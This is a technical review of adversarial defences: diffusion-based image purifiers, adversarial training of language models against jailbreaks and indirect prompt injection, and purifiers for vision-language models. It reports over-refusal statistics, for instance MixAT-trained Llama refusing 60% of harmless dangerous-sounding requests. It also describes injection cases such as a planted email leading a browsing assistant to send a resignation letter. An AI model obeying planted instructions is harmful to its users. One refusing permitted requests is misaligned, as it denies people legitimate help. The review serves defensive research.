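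Reported run times for DiffPure vary so much between papers that any speed-up measured against it is uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues report 4.13 seconds per ImageNet image, Lei and colleagues about 11, and Huang and colleagues about 25. The settings differ, and presumably the processors do too. *DRIFT* (2025), a paper on another fast defence, quotes DiffPure times that match the 2022 V100 figures minus the classifier's time. If its developers copied those figures and timed their own method on newer hardware, part of the claimed speed-up comes from the hardware.

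Reported times for OSCP also differ, from 0.1 seconds in its developers' paper to 0.8 in the comparison by Huang and colleagues, who list DBLP at 0.2. Both methods run a distilled version of the same image generator, so design alone is unlikely to explain the fourfold gap. The DBLP paper gives its own method's time as 0.1 seconds in the introduction and 0.2 in the results, and one sentence still has the placeholder "XXXX%" for the improvement over earlier methods.

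The NADD paper's headline claim is a 47-fold speed-up over Lee and Kim's purifier, which cleans each picture eight times in a row. The measured times, 46.98 seconds for Lee and Kim's purifier and 1.08 seconds for NADD, give a factor of 43.5. NADD is 3.8 times as fast as a single run of DiffPure. An appendix, which doesn't name the processor, lists 2.5 seconds for 20 time steps. That is hard to reconcile with 1.08 seconds for 29 steps.

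LightPure was up to ten times faster than DiffPure in a test where DiffPure used only 10 to 30 steps. DiffPure usually uses 75 to 100 steps on images this small. If it had done so here, LightPure's speed advantage would have been even larger, but DiffPure would probably also have been more robust.

### Whether the speed is free

NADD is the best evidence that a purifier can be made faster without becoming weaker. Nguyen and colleagues attacked it on CIFAR-10 with 200 steps, using gradients calculated through the whole purifier and averaged over 20 random runs. NADD kept 59.52% robust accuracy with WideResNet-28-10 and 60.01% with the larger WideResNet-70-16. Under a similar attack, Lee and Kim measured 46.84% and 51.13% for DiffPure. The DiffPure figures rely on a shortened copy of the purifier, so the gap is approximate, but NADD was clearly not weaker in these tests.

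NADD's lead on ImageNet is less certain. Nguyen and colleagues label their 44.23% as an AutoAttack result and compare it with 42.15% for Lee and Kim's purifier. Dai and colleagues list that 42.15% under projected gradient descent with averaging, which is usually the harder test for a purifier. On CIFAR-10, NADD scored 71.09% under AutoAttack and 59.52% under projected gradient descent with averaging. Its two-point lead on ImageNet may therefore reflect the difference between attacks.

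NADD has also not been tested against an attack designed around its correction step. Its developers name such a test as future work. The correction depends on the input much as GDMP's guidance does, so the test would have to include the gradient through the correction. Earlier tests of GDMP left out the corresponding gradient through its guidance.

For OSCP, the main result says little about an informed attacker. The undefended classifier scores 0% under AutoAttack in the same table, and the attacks on OSCP appear to be those same pictures, passed through the purifier afterwards. Three things support this:

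- The test gives DiffPure 73.02% on ImageNet, almost twice what Lee and Kim measured with the same classifier and budget. OSCP's 74.19% is only about a point higher.
- Doubling the budget to 8/255 left OSCP's accuracy under AutoAttack at 74.3%, on a smaller set of pictures. An attack that took the purifier into account should have done more damage. (Ordinary projected gradient descent at 8/255 did lower it, to 66.4%.)
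- A ready-made fast image generator, with neither the special training nor the outlines, already scored 72.4%, compared with 75.0% for the full method on the same 500 pictures.

DBLP shows a similar pattern. Huang and colleagues measured its robust accuracy at 75.6% with an attack budget of 4/255, and at 74.8% when they doubled both the budget and the number of attack steps. Their table lists these results beside 42.15% for Lee and Kim's purifier, which faced a much stronger attack.

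Both teams also tested against Diff-PGD, an attack that uses a diffusion model to craft its images, at 8/255. Across six classifiers, OSCP kept between 34.1% and 59.0%, and DBLP between 38.2% and 63.0%. DiffPure kept between 16.6% and 53.8%, though with less noise than its developers recommend for ImageNet. This test is the better evidence for the one-step methods, which outperformed DiffPure, but the attack ran for only ten steps and did not average over random runs.

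Lei and colleagues consider averaging unnecessary because their network is deterministic, but OSCP adds random noise before running the network, and they fixed the random seed in every experiment. If an operator used fresh noise for each request, an attacker would have reason to average and to resubmit failed pictures. A fixed seed would make resubmitting useless, but an attacker who learned the seed could target one known purification. In Liu and Wei's ImageNet test of a slower purifier, robust accuracy fell by more than half when the attacker knew the seed.

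The edge detector also needs its own test. It uses thresholds to identify edge pixels, so it passes back no useful gradient, and an attacker would have to substitute a smooth approximation. The outlines may also preserve part of the attack, as GDMP's guidance did.

Computing time is a weak reason to skip such tests. The attack that needs 400,000 network evaluations per picture against DiffPure needs 4,000 against a one-step purifier. At 0.1 seconds each, those forward passes take about seven minutes per picture.

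Khalili and colleagues ran a full-gradient test on LightPure, with 20 random runs per attack step, and report that it was more robust than their shortened DiffPure. They give most accuracies only in charts, and the figure of over 80% is for the grey-box attack. Their paper defines that attack in two ways. In one, the attacker has the classifier's gradients but knows nothing about the purifier. In the other, which is a harder test, the attacker builds the adversarial images on a substitute classifier and purifier. They regard white-box attacks as unrealistic on mobile systems because the attacker would need physical access to the device. But anyone who buys the product has that access, and a copy of the model extracted from one device could be used to attack others.

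The super-resolution purifier has the highest scores under an attack with averaging, at 66.87% on ImageNet and 80.86% on CIFAR-10 with the smaller classifier. However, Dai and colleagues let the attacker use gradients through the diffusion model but not through the blur, because their blur code cuts the gradient. An attacker can restore the gradient by rewriting a few lines of that code. Repairing a similar cut left CLIPure with no robustness, so these scores don't count as evidence until the attack is rerun with gradients passing through the blur.

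None of the papers on NADD, OSCP, DBLP or LightPure reports what happens when an attacker submits the same picture repeatedly. An operator could respond by purifying each picture several times and taking a majority vote, which a faster purifier makes more practical. Ten runs of OSCP would take about a second, roughly as long as one run of NADD. But no one has measured how robust such a vote would be with any of the four methods.

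## Adversarial training of language models

The fast purifiers all work on images. For text, most of the published evidence concerns adversarial training, which several developers now use on the assistants they sell. The main attacks on these assistants are jailbreaks, requests worded to get a reply that the model normally refuses, and indirect prompt injections, instructions planted in an email or web page that the model reads. A model should refuse a jailbreak, but it should ignore injected instructions and finish the user's task.

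### Why text attacks take so long to find

Projected gradient descent changes an input in small steps, but tokens are discrete, so the attacker has to choose among whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ ways to add 20 of them to a request.

Attack programs narrow this down by using the gradient to shortlist tokens and then running the model on each candidate. R2D2 (Mazeika and colleagues, 2024) trains a model on attacks found this way. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,565 forward and five backward passes for one training attack, or about 500 forward passes for each backward pass. The image classifiers described earlier typically needed ten forward and ten backward passes.

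### Training on perturbed embeddings

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Embeddings can change by any amount, so Xhonneux and colleagues perturb them instead of the tokens. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), takes ten steps of the form

δ ← δ + α · sign(∇ log p(ŷ | x + δ))

Here x is a harmful request in embedded form, δ is the perturbation, α is the step size and p(ŷ | x + δ) is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful reply ŷ. This attack pushes the model towards ŷ, whereas attacks on image classifiers usually push the model away from the right answer. The perturbation of each token is limited to 5% to 10% of the average length of an embedding. The perturbed embeddings usually don't match any real text, so they can't be typed as a prompt.

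The training loss has two parts:

loss = [log p(ŷ | x + δ) − log p(y | x + δ)] − log p(y_u | x_u)

The part in brackets makes the harmful reply ŷ less likely and a safe reply y more likely. The last term trains the model on ordinary requests x_u with good answers y_u. Mazeika and colleagues found that without such a term, a model could learn to refuse everything.

A second method, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations because it compares the model with its original version, p₀:

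loss = (h − 1/(2β))², where h = log [p(y | x + δ) / p₀(y | x)] − log [p(ŷ | x + δ) / p₀(ŷ | x)]

The quantity h measures how far training has shifted the model's preference towards the safe reply, and β sets the target for h. With β = 0.25 the target is 2, which means multiplying the odds of the safe reply over the harmful one by e², or about 7.4. The loss rises again past the target, which keeps the model from drifting too far.

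Xhonneux and colleagues compare the computation as follows:

| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes to compute one attack | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Training updates | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Examples per update | 256 | 64 | 64 |
| Passes in the whole run | 165.6 million | 0.23 million | 0.55 million |
| Time per update, one Nvidia A100 | 1,567.8 s | 3.2 s | 3.2 s |

The reported saving is a factor of 299, which matches the total for CAPO. The total for CAT gives a factor of about 708. Time per update differs by a factor of 490, but each R2D2 update processes four times as many examples, so time per example differs by a factor of about 122.

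The saving in money is much smaller than the saving in passes, probably in part because processors can run many candidate texts in parallel. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) reports that training Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, costs $192 with R2D2 and $20 with CAT. Still, at $20, a developer can afford to repeat the training whenever attacks change.

When Xhonneux and colleagues ran CAPO on Gemma, a small Google model, without any perturbations, the model became no more robust, so the attacks are essential. Using one attack step instead of ten gave about as much robustness and would cut the computation further, but it reduced the model's usefulness slightly more.

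### What embedding attacks miss

CAT protects against some real-text attacks better than others. Dékány and colleagues tested it on Llama-3-8B with several published attacks. Attacks that append optimised strings of tokens succeeded on 47.5% of harmful requests before training and 7.5% after it. An attack that uses another language model to keep rewording the request succeeded on 67.5% before and 70% after. Purifiers have a similar weakness, since they remove unnatural changes better than natural-looking ones.

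MixAT addresses this by also training on reworded requests. In about half of the training batches, it perturbs the embeddings of a persuasive rewording of the harmful request, so the model trains on inputs close to a real attack. Dékány and colleagues found that combining rewordings and perturbations generally made models more robust than using either alone.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, reason that a model represents more abstract features there, so training might reach the mechanisms behind harmful behaviour. They combine perturbations at four layers with embedding attacks. On Llama-3-8B, the success rate of the rewording attack fell from 8.9% to 3.3%, and that of an attack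 that writes the beginning of the model's answer fell from 48.8% to 6.8%. Their method used over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2 but only about 36 times fewer processor hours, another sign that pass counts exaggerate the saving in computation.

The next table shows test results from Dékány and colleagues. "Broken" is the share of harmful requests for which at least one attack worked. "Answered" is the share of 250 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model answered.

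| Model and training | Broken | Answered | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, undefended | 100% | 98.8% | – |
| R2D2 | 77.5% | 33.6% | $192 |
| CAT | 67.5% | 50.0% | $20 |
| MixAT | 15.0% | 74.0% | $11 |
| MixAT with some optimised strings | 7.5% | 56.4% | $80 |
| Llama-3-8B, undefended | 90.0% | 98.0% | – |
| CAT | 82.5% | 48.4% | $32 |
| LAT, retrained | 67.5% | 84.4% | $7 |
| MixAT | 25.0% | 40.0% | $22 |
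| Qwen2.5-32B, undefended | 100% | 98.8% | – |
| CAT | 82.5% | 42.0% | $113 |
| MixAT | 7.5% | 47.2% | $53 |

MixAT is clearly the most robust of the cheap methods, and training a model with 32 billion parameters costs tens of dollars. But the Llama model trained this way refuses 60% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. These requests are deliberately difficult, so the refusal rate would be far lower in ordinary use, but operators would still need to take it into account.

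The attack figures come from only 40 harmful requests per model, because optimised attacks take so much computation. A measured rate of 15% means six successes, and the true rate could plausibly be between 7% and 29%. Results also vary between teams. On Zephyr, Xhonneux and colleagues report that the rewording attack succeeded on 40% of requests against R2D2 and 10% against CAT. Dékány and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for the released CAT model. They also could not reproduce the released LAT version of Llama-3-8B, which failed on only 40% of requests.

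The attacks used in training need to be updated as the model changes. When Dékány and colleagues prepared all the attacks in advance on the original model, the share of broken requests rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama. This supports the earlier doubt about Google's Magika experiment, which also used attacks prepared in advance.

### Theory and reweighting

Why should a perturbation that matches no text protect against attacks made of text? Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, study a much simpler model that can be analysed exactly. It sees N worked examples of a linear relationship and must predict the next value, while an attacker alters the last M examples by at most ρ each. Leaving out constants, they prove that the error of the trained model is at most of the order of

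(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) + 1

Here ε is the perturbation budget in training. The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest of them. For a fixed embedding matrix, a larger ε lowers the bound, even though the attacker perturbs the inputs and training perturbs only their embeddings.

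This mechanism is plausible, but the proof covers a one-layer linear model and a simplified training loss. Real jailbreaks are also meant to elicit a harmful reply rather than spoil a numerical prediction. The formula limits only the error under attack, so it doesn't show how much less useful a larger ε may make the model.

Fu and Wang did measure the loss of usefulness. Their improved method, ER-CAT, adds a penalty that keeps the singular values close together. The table shows usefulness as the share of comparisons in which a judge model preferred the tested model's answer to an older OpenAI model's answer. The attack appends optimised strings of tokens to the prompt.

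| Model | Usefulness: original / CAT / ER-CAT | Attack success: original / CAT / ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 76.9 / 36.7 / 65.1% | 84.6 / 12.6 / 16.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0 / 15.8 / 29.1% | 74.6 / 7.4 / 7.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 86.7 / 67.5 / 65.8% | 41.0 / 23.6 / 15.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.0 / 45.7 / 29.7% | 11.2 / 3.4 / 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.1 / 77.1 / 74.1% | 71.2 / 20.6 / 16.8% |
| Gemma-2B | 64.0 / 41.8 / 40.4% | 41.8 / 18.0 / 16.0% |

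ER-CAT restored much of Vicuna's usefulness but made Llama-3.1 considerably worse. The gains are also hard to attribute to the penalty, because Fu and Wang gave the safety part of the loss a weight of 0.5 in CAT and only 0.1 in ER-CAT, and a lower weight alone could preserve usefulness. When they varied the strength of the penalty, the results showed no clear trend. Training took between 6 and 18 minutes with either method.

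The collapse of Mistral-7B under CAT is easy to miss with other tests. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, trained a slightly older Mistral-7B with CAT, and its average score on three multiple-choice tests and a set of harmless requests fell only from 76.1% to 75.8%. The settings differed, but answering multiple-choice questions is also much easier for a model than writing a good answer. Xhonneux and colleagues had already warned that such tests can miss problems, because many leave out the formatting that marks a conversation, and the R2D2 model refused far more often when that formatting was present. R2D2 declined a request that began "Tell me a story" but agreed when the user asked politely, and politeness also got it to answer a dangerous request.

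Zhang, Birrell and colleagues change how training combines the losses from different attacks. An ordinary average lets many easy examples drown out a few that still succeed. Their method, WARDEN, minimises

λr + (λ + κ) · log E[exp(L / (λ + κ))]

where L is the loss on one attacked example and E the average over examples. The number r limits how far the weights may depart from equal, κ is a small constant for stability, and λ adjusts during training. Each example ends up with a weight proportional to exp(L / (λ + κ)). Take two examples with losses of 1 and 3. If λ + κ is 10, the harder one gets 55% of the weight, and if it is 1, the harder one gets 88%.

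On Mistral-7B trained with CAPO, this reduced average attack success from 44.1% to 20.6% with almost no change in the usefulness scores. On Zephyr-7B, attack success fell from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of simple harmless requests that the model answered also fell, from 97.5% to 47.5%. With one version of WARDEN, Llama-3-8B resisted every attack but refused 35% of the harmless requests. Adding WARDEN to MixAT worked better. It lowered attack success on the same model from 3.1% to 1.3%, and the model answered all 40 harmless requests.

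Giving hard examples more weight helps only if the training set contains them, and the four attacks in that study do not include the automated rewording that defeated CAT in the tests by Dékány and colleagues.

### Training deployed assistants against prompt injection

Google has published the most detailed before-and-after figures, in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The team wrote varied conversations in which the model uses tools such as email, generated attacks that misled it, and then produced a correct response to each attack, in which the model carried on with the user's task. They fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on the results and applied further reinforcement learning, which rewards good behaviour instead of supplying an example to copy.

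The tests measured how often planted text made the model send a user's passport number to the attacker. The training included the email tool but not the calendar tool. Of the three attack programs, TAP and Actor Critic generate natural language, while Beam Search builds strings of unusual tokens.

| Attack program | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
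|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

On average, attack success fell by 47 percentage points. As with CAT, most of the protection is against unnatural strings. The best natural-language attack still nearly always worked on the tool left out of training. The table also compares two generations of Gemini, so it does not isolate the effect of adversarial training. Shi and colleagues think the newer model was probably easier to attack in plain language because it is better at following instructions, in which case adversarial training lowered attack success by more than the measured drop.

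When the team reused 1,799 prompts with attacks designed for Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. This test alone would have made the new model look more robust than it was, because only attacks designed for that model showed how vulnerable it remained.

Shi and colleagues report no noticeable loss of general ability and say that Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other leading models on a public leaderboard. Most of the small research models had worse results. Google mixed its adversarial data into the model's wider training, and the correct response in that data was to complete a task, so the model was less likely to learn blanket refusal. However, a leaderboard score is a coarse measure, and the report doesn't give the rate at which the trained model wrongly refused requests.

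In the calendar test, a written warning protected better than adversarial training. An instruction not to reveal private information, placed after the retrieved text, limited TAP's success rate to 10.8% on the older Gemini 2.0. Combining the warning with adversarial training lowered the rate to 6.2%. A warning adds only a few tokens to the prompt, but this one would also stop users from sharing their own details with people they trust.

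OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes training as a repeating cycle. Atlas is a web browser in which ChatGPT can click and type for the user. OpenAI trained a language model to attack this assistant. The attacker could rehearse each attempt in a simulator and read the assistant's private reasoning. In one attack, a planted email led the assistant to send a resignation letter to the user's boss when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained a new version of the assistant on the successful attacks and released it to all users.

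OpenAI gives no attack success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders cannot tell how much it helped. The company says that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and plans to keep repeating the cycle.

Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning, rewarding Claude for recognising and refusing instructions planted in simulated web pages. In its browsing tests, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each setting. Without other safeguards, 13.8% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.0% against Claude Opus 4.5. With improved safeguards, including classifiers that scan everything the model reads, the rates fell to 1.9% and 1.4%. The safeguards made a larger difference in these tests than the choice of model. The tests do not isolate the effect of adversarial training, because they compare different models rather than one model before and after training.

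Retrying helps attackers here, as it does against purifiers. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a separate test by the security firm Gray Swan, in which strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, about 99% of attacks would succeed within 100 attempts, so some situations must be much harder to attack than others.

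Newer models resist prompt injection considerably better. According to Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the model improved more on prompt injection than on any other agent safety test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the attack success rate in a Gray Swan test, with 15 attempts allowed, fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. In 129 browsing scenarios, the attack success rate was 3.7% for Opus 5 alone and zero with two extra layers, one that scans incoming text and one that blocks dangerous actions. Zero successes in 129 scenarios are compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. The smaller Sonnet 5 reached 0.93% without the extra layers, so larger models are not always more robust.

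### What this means for a running service

As with other models, adversarial training adds no delay to live requests. Many of the methods above train only small add-on matrices, which a developer can merge into the model's existing parameters before launch. The extra layers around Claude can add delay because they process live requests. Anthropic's browser assistant also asks for confirmation before some risky actions, and responding can take a user far longer than any computation.

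Adversarial training harms users mainly by causing unnecessary refusals. If a service promises a useful answer to 99% of requests, refusing 2% of legitimate ones breaks the promise, even if it refuses them quickly. Dékány and colleagues scaled the add-on matrices of a MixAT model to between 50% and 100% of their trained strength and kept good robustness with little loss of usefulness. An operator can adjust this scaling to correct excessive refusals without another training run.

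For small models, training is a small part of the work in each new round. Xhonneux and colleagues used at least 1,904 processor hours for their whole study, while Dékány and colleagues estimate that a single CAT run takes about 13. For an assistant that acts on email or bank accounts, finding attacks and checking the new version will likely take more effort than training it.

An alternative to adversarial training is to clean the text before the assistant reads it, which corresponds to purification. In the simplest version, a second model paraphrases the text to try to disrupt carefully worded attacks. Shi and colleagues tested this on text retrieved by Gemini 2.0 and found it only marginally successful, even against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. A faithful paraphrase preserves the meaning of a planted plain-language instruction, so the instruction can still do harm.

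Paraphrasing is also slow, because the second model has to write out the whole text before the assistant can start. At 15 milliseconds per token, the strictest limit in the MLPerf tests, a 500-token email takes 7.5 seconds, while the limit for the first token of an answer is around two seconds. If an assistant opens several pages in turn, the delay repeats for each page. A denoiser that corrupts some words and restores them all at once would need a fixed number of passes instead of one per token, so it could be much faster. Removing an instruction that reads like ordinary text would still be difficult.

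## Defending image generators and vision-language models

Purification suits images better than text, since many attacks on images rely on faint perturbations. Research on diffusion models and robustness has three aims that are easy to confuse, and success at one is not evidence of success at the others. Some researchers protect a generator from altered inputs, such as the photos a user uploads to customise it. Some use a generator to protect another model, as DiffPure does for classifiers. Others train a generator to handle its own errors, with no attacker involved.

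### Training a generator against its own errors

*Improved Diffusion-based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses adversarial training to improve the pictures that diffusion models generate. In ordinary training, the network learns to denoise real pictures with random noise added. When it generates a picture, each step starts from the previous step's output, which already contains small errors. The network wasn't trained on such inputs, so the errors build up, especially when the sampler takes a few large steps.

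The remedy is to train the network on the most damaging small error:

min_θ E [ max_δ ‖ε_θ(√ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε + δ, t) − (ε + δ/√(1 − ᾱ_t))‖² ], where ‖δ‖ ≤ η

Here x₀ is a clean picture, ε is Gaussian noise, ε_θ is the network's estimate of that noise at step t, δ is a perturbation of length at most η, and ᾱ_t falls as the noise increases. When δ is zero, this is the ordinary training loss. The term δ/√(1 − ᾱ_t) trains the network to include the perturbation in its noise estimate, so that removing the estimated noise still leads back to x₀.

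The inner loop uses "free" adversarial training. It starts with the perturbation δ at zero and replays each noisy picture three or five times, moving δ a fixed distance and updating the network each time. Training therefore takes about as much computation as standard training with the same number of updates. Wang, Yi and colleagues found it 2.6 times as fast as multi-step adversarial training, with similar or better results. They mostly fine-tuned existing models, for 150,000 iterations on CIFAR-10 and 50,000 on ImageNet.

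The table shows results for ImageNet pictures 64 pixels wide with one common sampler. The score is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated pictures with real ones as a group, and a lower score is better.

| Training | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.92 | 27.63 | 12.85 | 5.30 |
| More ordinary training | 78.87 | 27.82 | 12.80 | 5.26 |
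| Random perturbations | 67.12 | 22.60 | 8.66 | 3.83 |
| Adversarial perturbations | 45.65 | 19.18 | 8.28 | 4.01 |

More ordinary training changed almost nothing, so the improvement comes from the perturbations. Searching for the worst perturbations helps most at five steps, while random ones do slightly better at 50. The method can save a few steps but can't halve the number, since the adversarially trained model at ten steps is still worse than the original at 20. At eight steps it scored 23.79, better than the original at ten. The method also improved the score of a fast text-to-image model based on Stable Diffusion from 12.62 to 10.68 at eight steps, and the pictures matched their prompts about as well as before.

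These experiments measure the quality of ordinary generated pictures, so they show robustness to sampling error but not to an attacker, despite the paper's title. The perturbation δ alters a half-finished picture inside the generator. Users of an online service normally cannot reach that picture, but they can change the prompt, which this training does not cover. The training might help a purifier, or a service that starts from an uploaded picture, because an attacker's perturbation would then reach the noisy picture, but this would need its own test.

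### Protecting a classifier without cleaning the picture

A diffusion model can also help a classifier without generating images. In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) add noise to a picture, pass it once through a fixed diffusion network and train a small classifier on the network's internal activations. The method needs one pass through the diffusion network instead of DiffPure's hundred or so, and training doesn't require generating attacks.

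The robustness results are uneven. On CIFAR-10, one version had 73% accuracy on clean images, 56% under AutoAttack, and only 39% under 20 steps of ordinary projected gradient descent. AutoAttack should lower accuracy at least as much as projected gradient descent, so the random noise probably made it less effective. Another version showed the opposite pattern, with 49% under projected gradient descent and 5% under AutoAttack. Yagoda and colleagues fairly describe the method as a low-compute alternative that is less accurate than the best adversarially trained models.

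*CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) is much faster than DiffPure because it cleans a picture's embedding instead of the picture itself. It builds on CLIP, a model that turns pictures and captions into vectors, called embeddings, which point in similar directions when a picture and caption match. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing its vector with those of captions such as "a photo of a dog". CLIPure adjusts the picture's vector in ten steps before this comparison. CLIPure-Diff uses a diffusion model from the image generator DALL-E 2 to move the vector towards more probable ones. CLIPure-Cos needs no generator and moves the vector towards that of an unfinished caption, "a photo of a".

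On an Nvidia 4090 GPU, plain CLIP took 0.36 milliseconds per image, CLIPure-Cos 0.41, CLIPure-Diff about 10 and DiffPure 2,220. Either version of CLIPure might be fast enough even for a driving system. CLIPure's published robust accuracy was also high, including 72.6% on ImageNet for CLIPure-Cos.

These robustness figures came from the tests with the cut gradient. Zhang, Bi and colleagues confirm this fault in a later version of their paper. They retested with Square Attack, which needs only the model's output scores, not its gradient. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, CLIPure-Cos had 3.32% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

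Their explanation is that after ten steps, CLIPure-Cos leaves the vector pointing almost in its original direction. Each step follows the gradient of the cosine similarity, which is always perpendicular to the current vector. The step size of 30 is far too large for a small correction, so the vector swings back and forth. Averaged over 13 datasets, CLIPure-Cos had 73.45% clean accuracy and 3.56% under attack, compared with 73.48% and 3.61% for CLIP with no defence.

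CLIPure-Diff averaged about 59% accuracy under Square Attack, so it may help against attackers who can only send queries. Its accuracy fell to 0.1% against an informed attacker, even though that attack used only BPDA, a crude gradient approximation.

The new tests also compared CLIPure-Diff with FARE and TeCoA, two adversarially trained versions of CLIP, but probably ran ordinary CLIP in place of both. They list the same clean accuracy for FARE and TeCoA on all 13 datasets, including 95.51% on CIFAR-10, where the original paper reported 77.7% and 79.6%. If the tests did run ordinary CLIP, CLIPure-Diff's large lead over the two, which averaged less than 5% accuracy under attack, is not evidence about adversarial training.

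### Purifying pictures before a vision-language model answers

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures or writes captions for them. An image encoder, often CLIP's, turns the picture into vectors, which a language model processes together with the user's text. A small perturbation of the picture can therefore make the whole answer wrong or steer it towards text the attacker chose.

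Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, designed a purifier for these models called DiffCAP. DiffPure adds the same amount of noise to every picture, while DiffCAP chooses the amount for each one:

1. Add a little noise, moving the diffusion time forward by 0.01.
2. Compute the noisy picture's CLIP embedding and compare it with the previous one.
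3. Repeat until the cosine similarity between two successive embeddings reaches 0.96.
4. Remove the noise with a diffusion model and pass the picture on.

Developers set the threshold using 100 pairs of clean and attacked pictures. They add noise to both groups until their similarity scores look alike. Most pictures need far less noise than DiffPure usually adds, so the slow reverse process is shorter.

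A theorem in the paper gives a condition under which noise alone restores the right label:

‖ε_a‖ < (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

ε_a is the perturbation, and σ is the noise level relative to the picture. The model labels noisy copies of the clean picture correctly with probability at least p₁ and gives any one wrong label with probability at most p₂. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. At a diffusion time of 0.075, σ is about 0.26, so even with p₁ = 99% and p₂ = 1%, the condition covers only perturbations with a length below about 0.6. Changing every colour value of a picture 224 pixels wide by 2/255 gives a perturbation with a length of about 6. The theorem therefore does not cover the attacks in the experiments, so the case for DiffCAP depends on the measurements.

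The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5, an open model with seven billion parameters, on 500 pictures per task. The attack budget was 4/255. The caption score measures agreement with captions written by people, and the other scores are percentages. Each cell shows the score on clean pictures, then on attacked ones. The times come from a test with another model, OpenFlamingo.

| Defence | Captions | General questions | Questions about text in the picture | Added time |
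|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 / 3.1 | 74.5 / 0.0 | 37.1 / 0.0 | – |
| FARE encoder | 102.4 / 40.9 | 68.3 / 30.5 | 27.6 / 10.9 | None |
| Learned JPEG compression | 113.3 / 77.2 | 68.8 / 45.8 | 34.6 / 21.1 | 0.01 s |
| CLIPure | 115.1 / 3.4 | 73.3 / 2.1 | 36.1 / 1.4 | 0.01 s |
| DiffPure | 106.5 / 105.0 | 67.3 / 66.0 | 20.9 / 22.2 | 2.3 s |
| DiffCAP | 120.4 / 116.9 | 70.3 / 68.5 | 28.3 / 28.9 | 1.1 s |

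Another reason CLIPure fails here is that it cleans only the vector that summarises the image, while the language model relies mainly on the image's other vectors.

Purification reduces accuracy most when the answer depends on fine detail. On questions about text in clean pictures, LLaVA lost 44% of its correct answers with DiffPure and 24% with DiffCAP. Either loss would be noticeable in a service that reads receipts or road signs. DiffCAP also alters pictures less. Attacked pictures purified with DiffCAP typically differed from the clean originals by about 8 colour levels, compared with about 14 for DiffPure.

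The comparison in the table is also biased towards purifiers over adversarial training, because the attacker knew the vision-language model but not the purifier. An adversarially trained encoder is part of the model, so the attack presumably took it into account.

Fu and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack with a budget of 8/255, averaging over three random runs. DiffCAP's caption score with LLaVA fell only from 122.2 to 114.9. But this attack also used BPDA, and earlier tests with BPDA had greatly overstated DiffPure's robustness. The team also set a minimum amount of noise for budgets above 4/255, but an operator would not know the budget in advance. The test covered 100 pictures per dataset. It did not target the stopping rule, so an attacker might be able to make the embeddings settle early, causing DiffCAP to add too little noise.

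DiffCAP removed most of the effect of attacks that steer the model's answer. The average similarity between the answer and the attacker's chosen text was 0.42 for clean pictures, 0.76 under the strongest attack and 0.44 after purification. In a jailbreak test on MiniGPT-4, the model gave forbidden answers to 16 of 40 harmful requests with a clean picture, 24 with an attacked one and 14 with the purified one. Purification removed the advantage the attacker gained from the picture, but the model still answered more than a third of the requests. A purifier that keeps printed text readable would also fail to remove an instruction written in the picture.

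DiffCAP takes 1.1 seconds on average, more than half of the two seconds that the MLPerf rules typically allow before the first token of an answer. The time depends on the picture, so the slowest requests will take longer. The fixed defences have more predictable running times. Learned compression takes a hundredth of a second but almost stops working at an attack budget of 16/255, where the caption score with LLaVA was 5.0, compared with 109.7 for DiffCAP.

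*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) avoids some of the work of full purification by combining a light pass of DiffPure with a model fine-tuned to tolerate random noise, so the purifier can leave some noise behind. On prompts that tend to draw toxic text, the combination worked better than JailGuard, an earlier defence.

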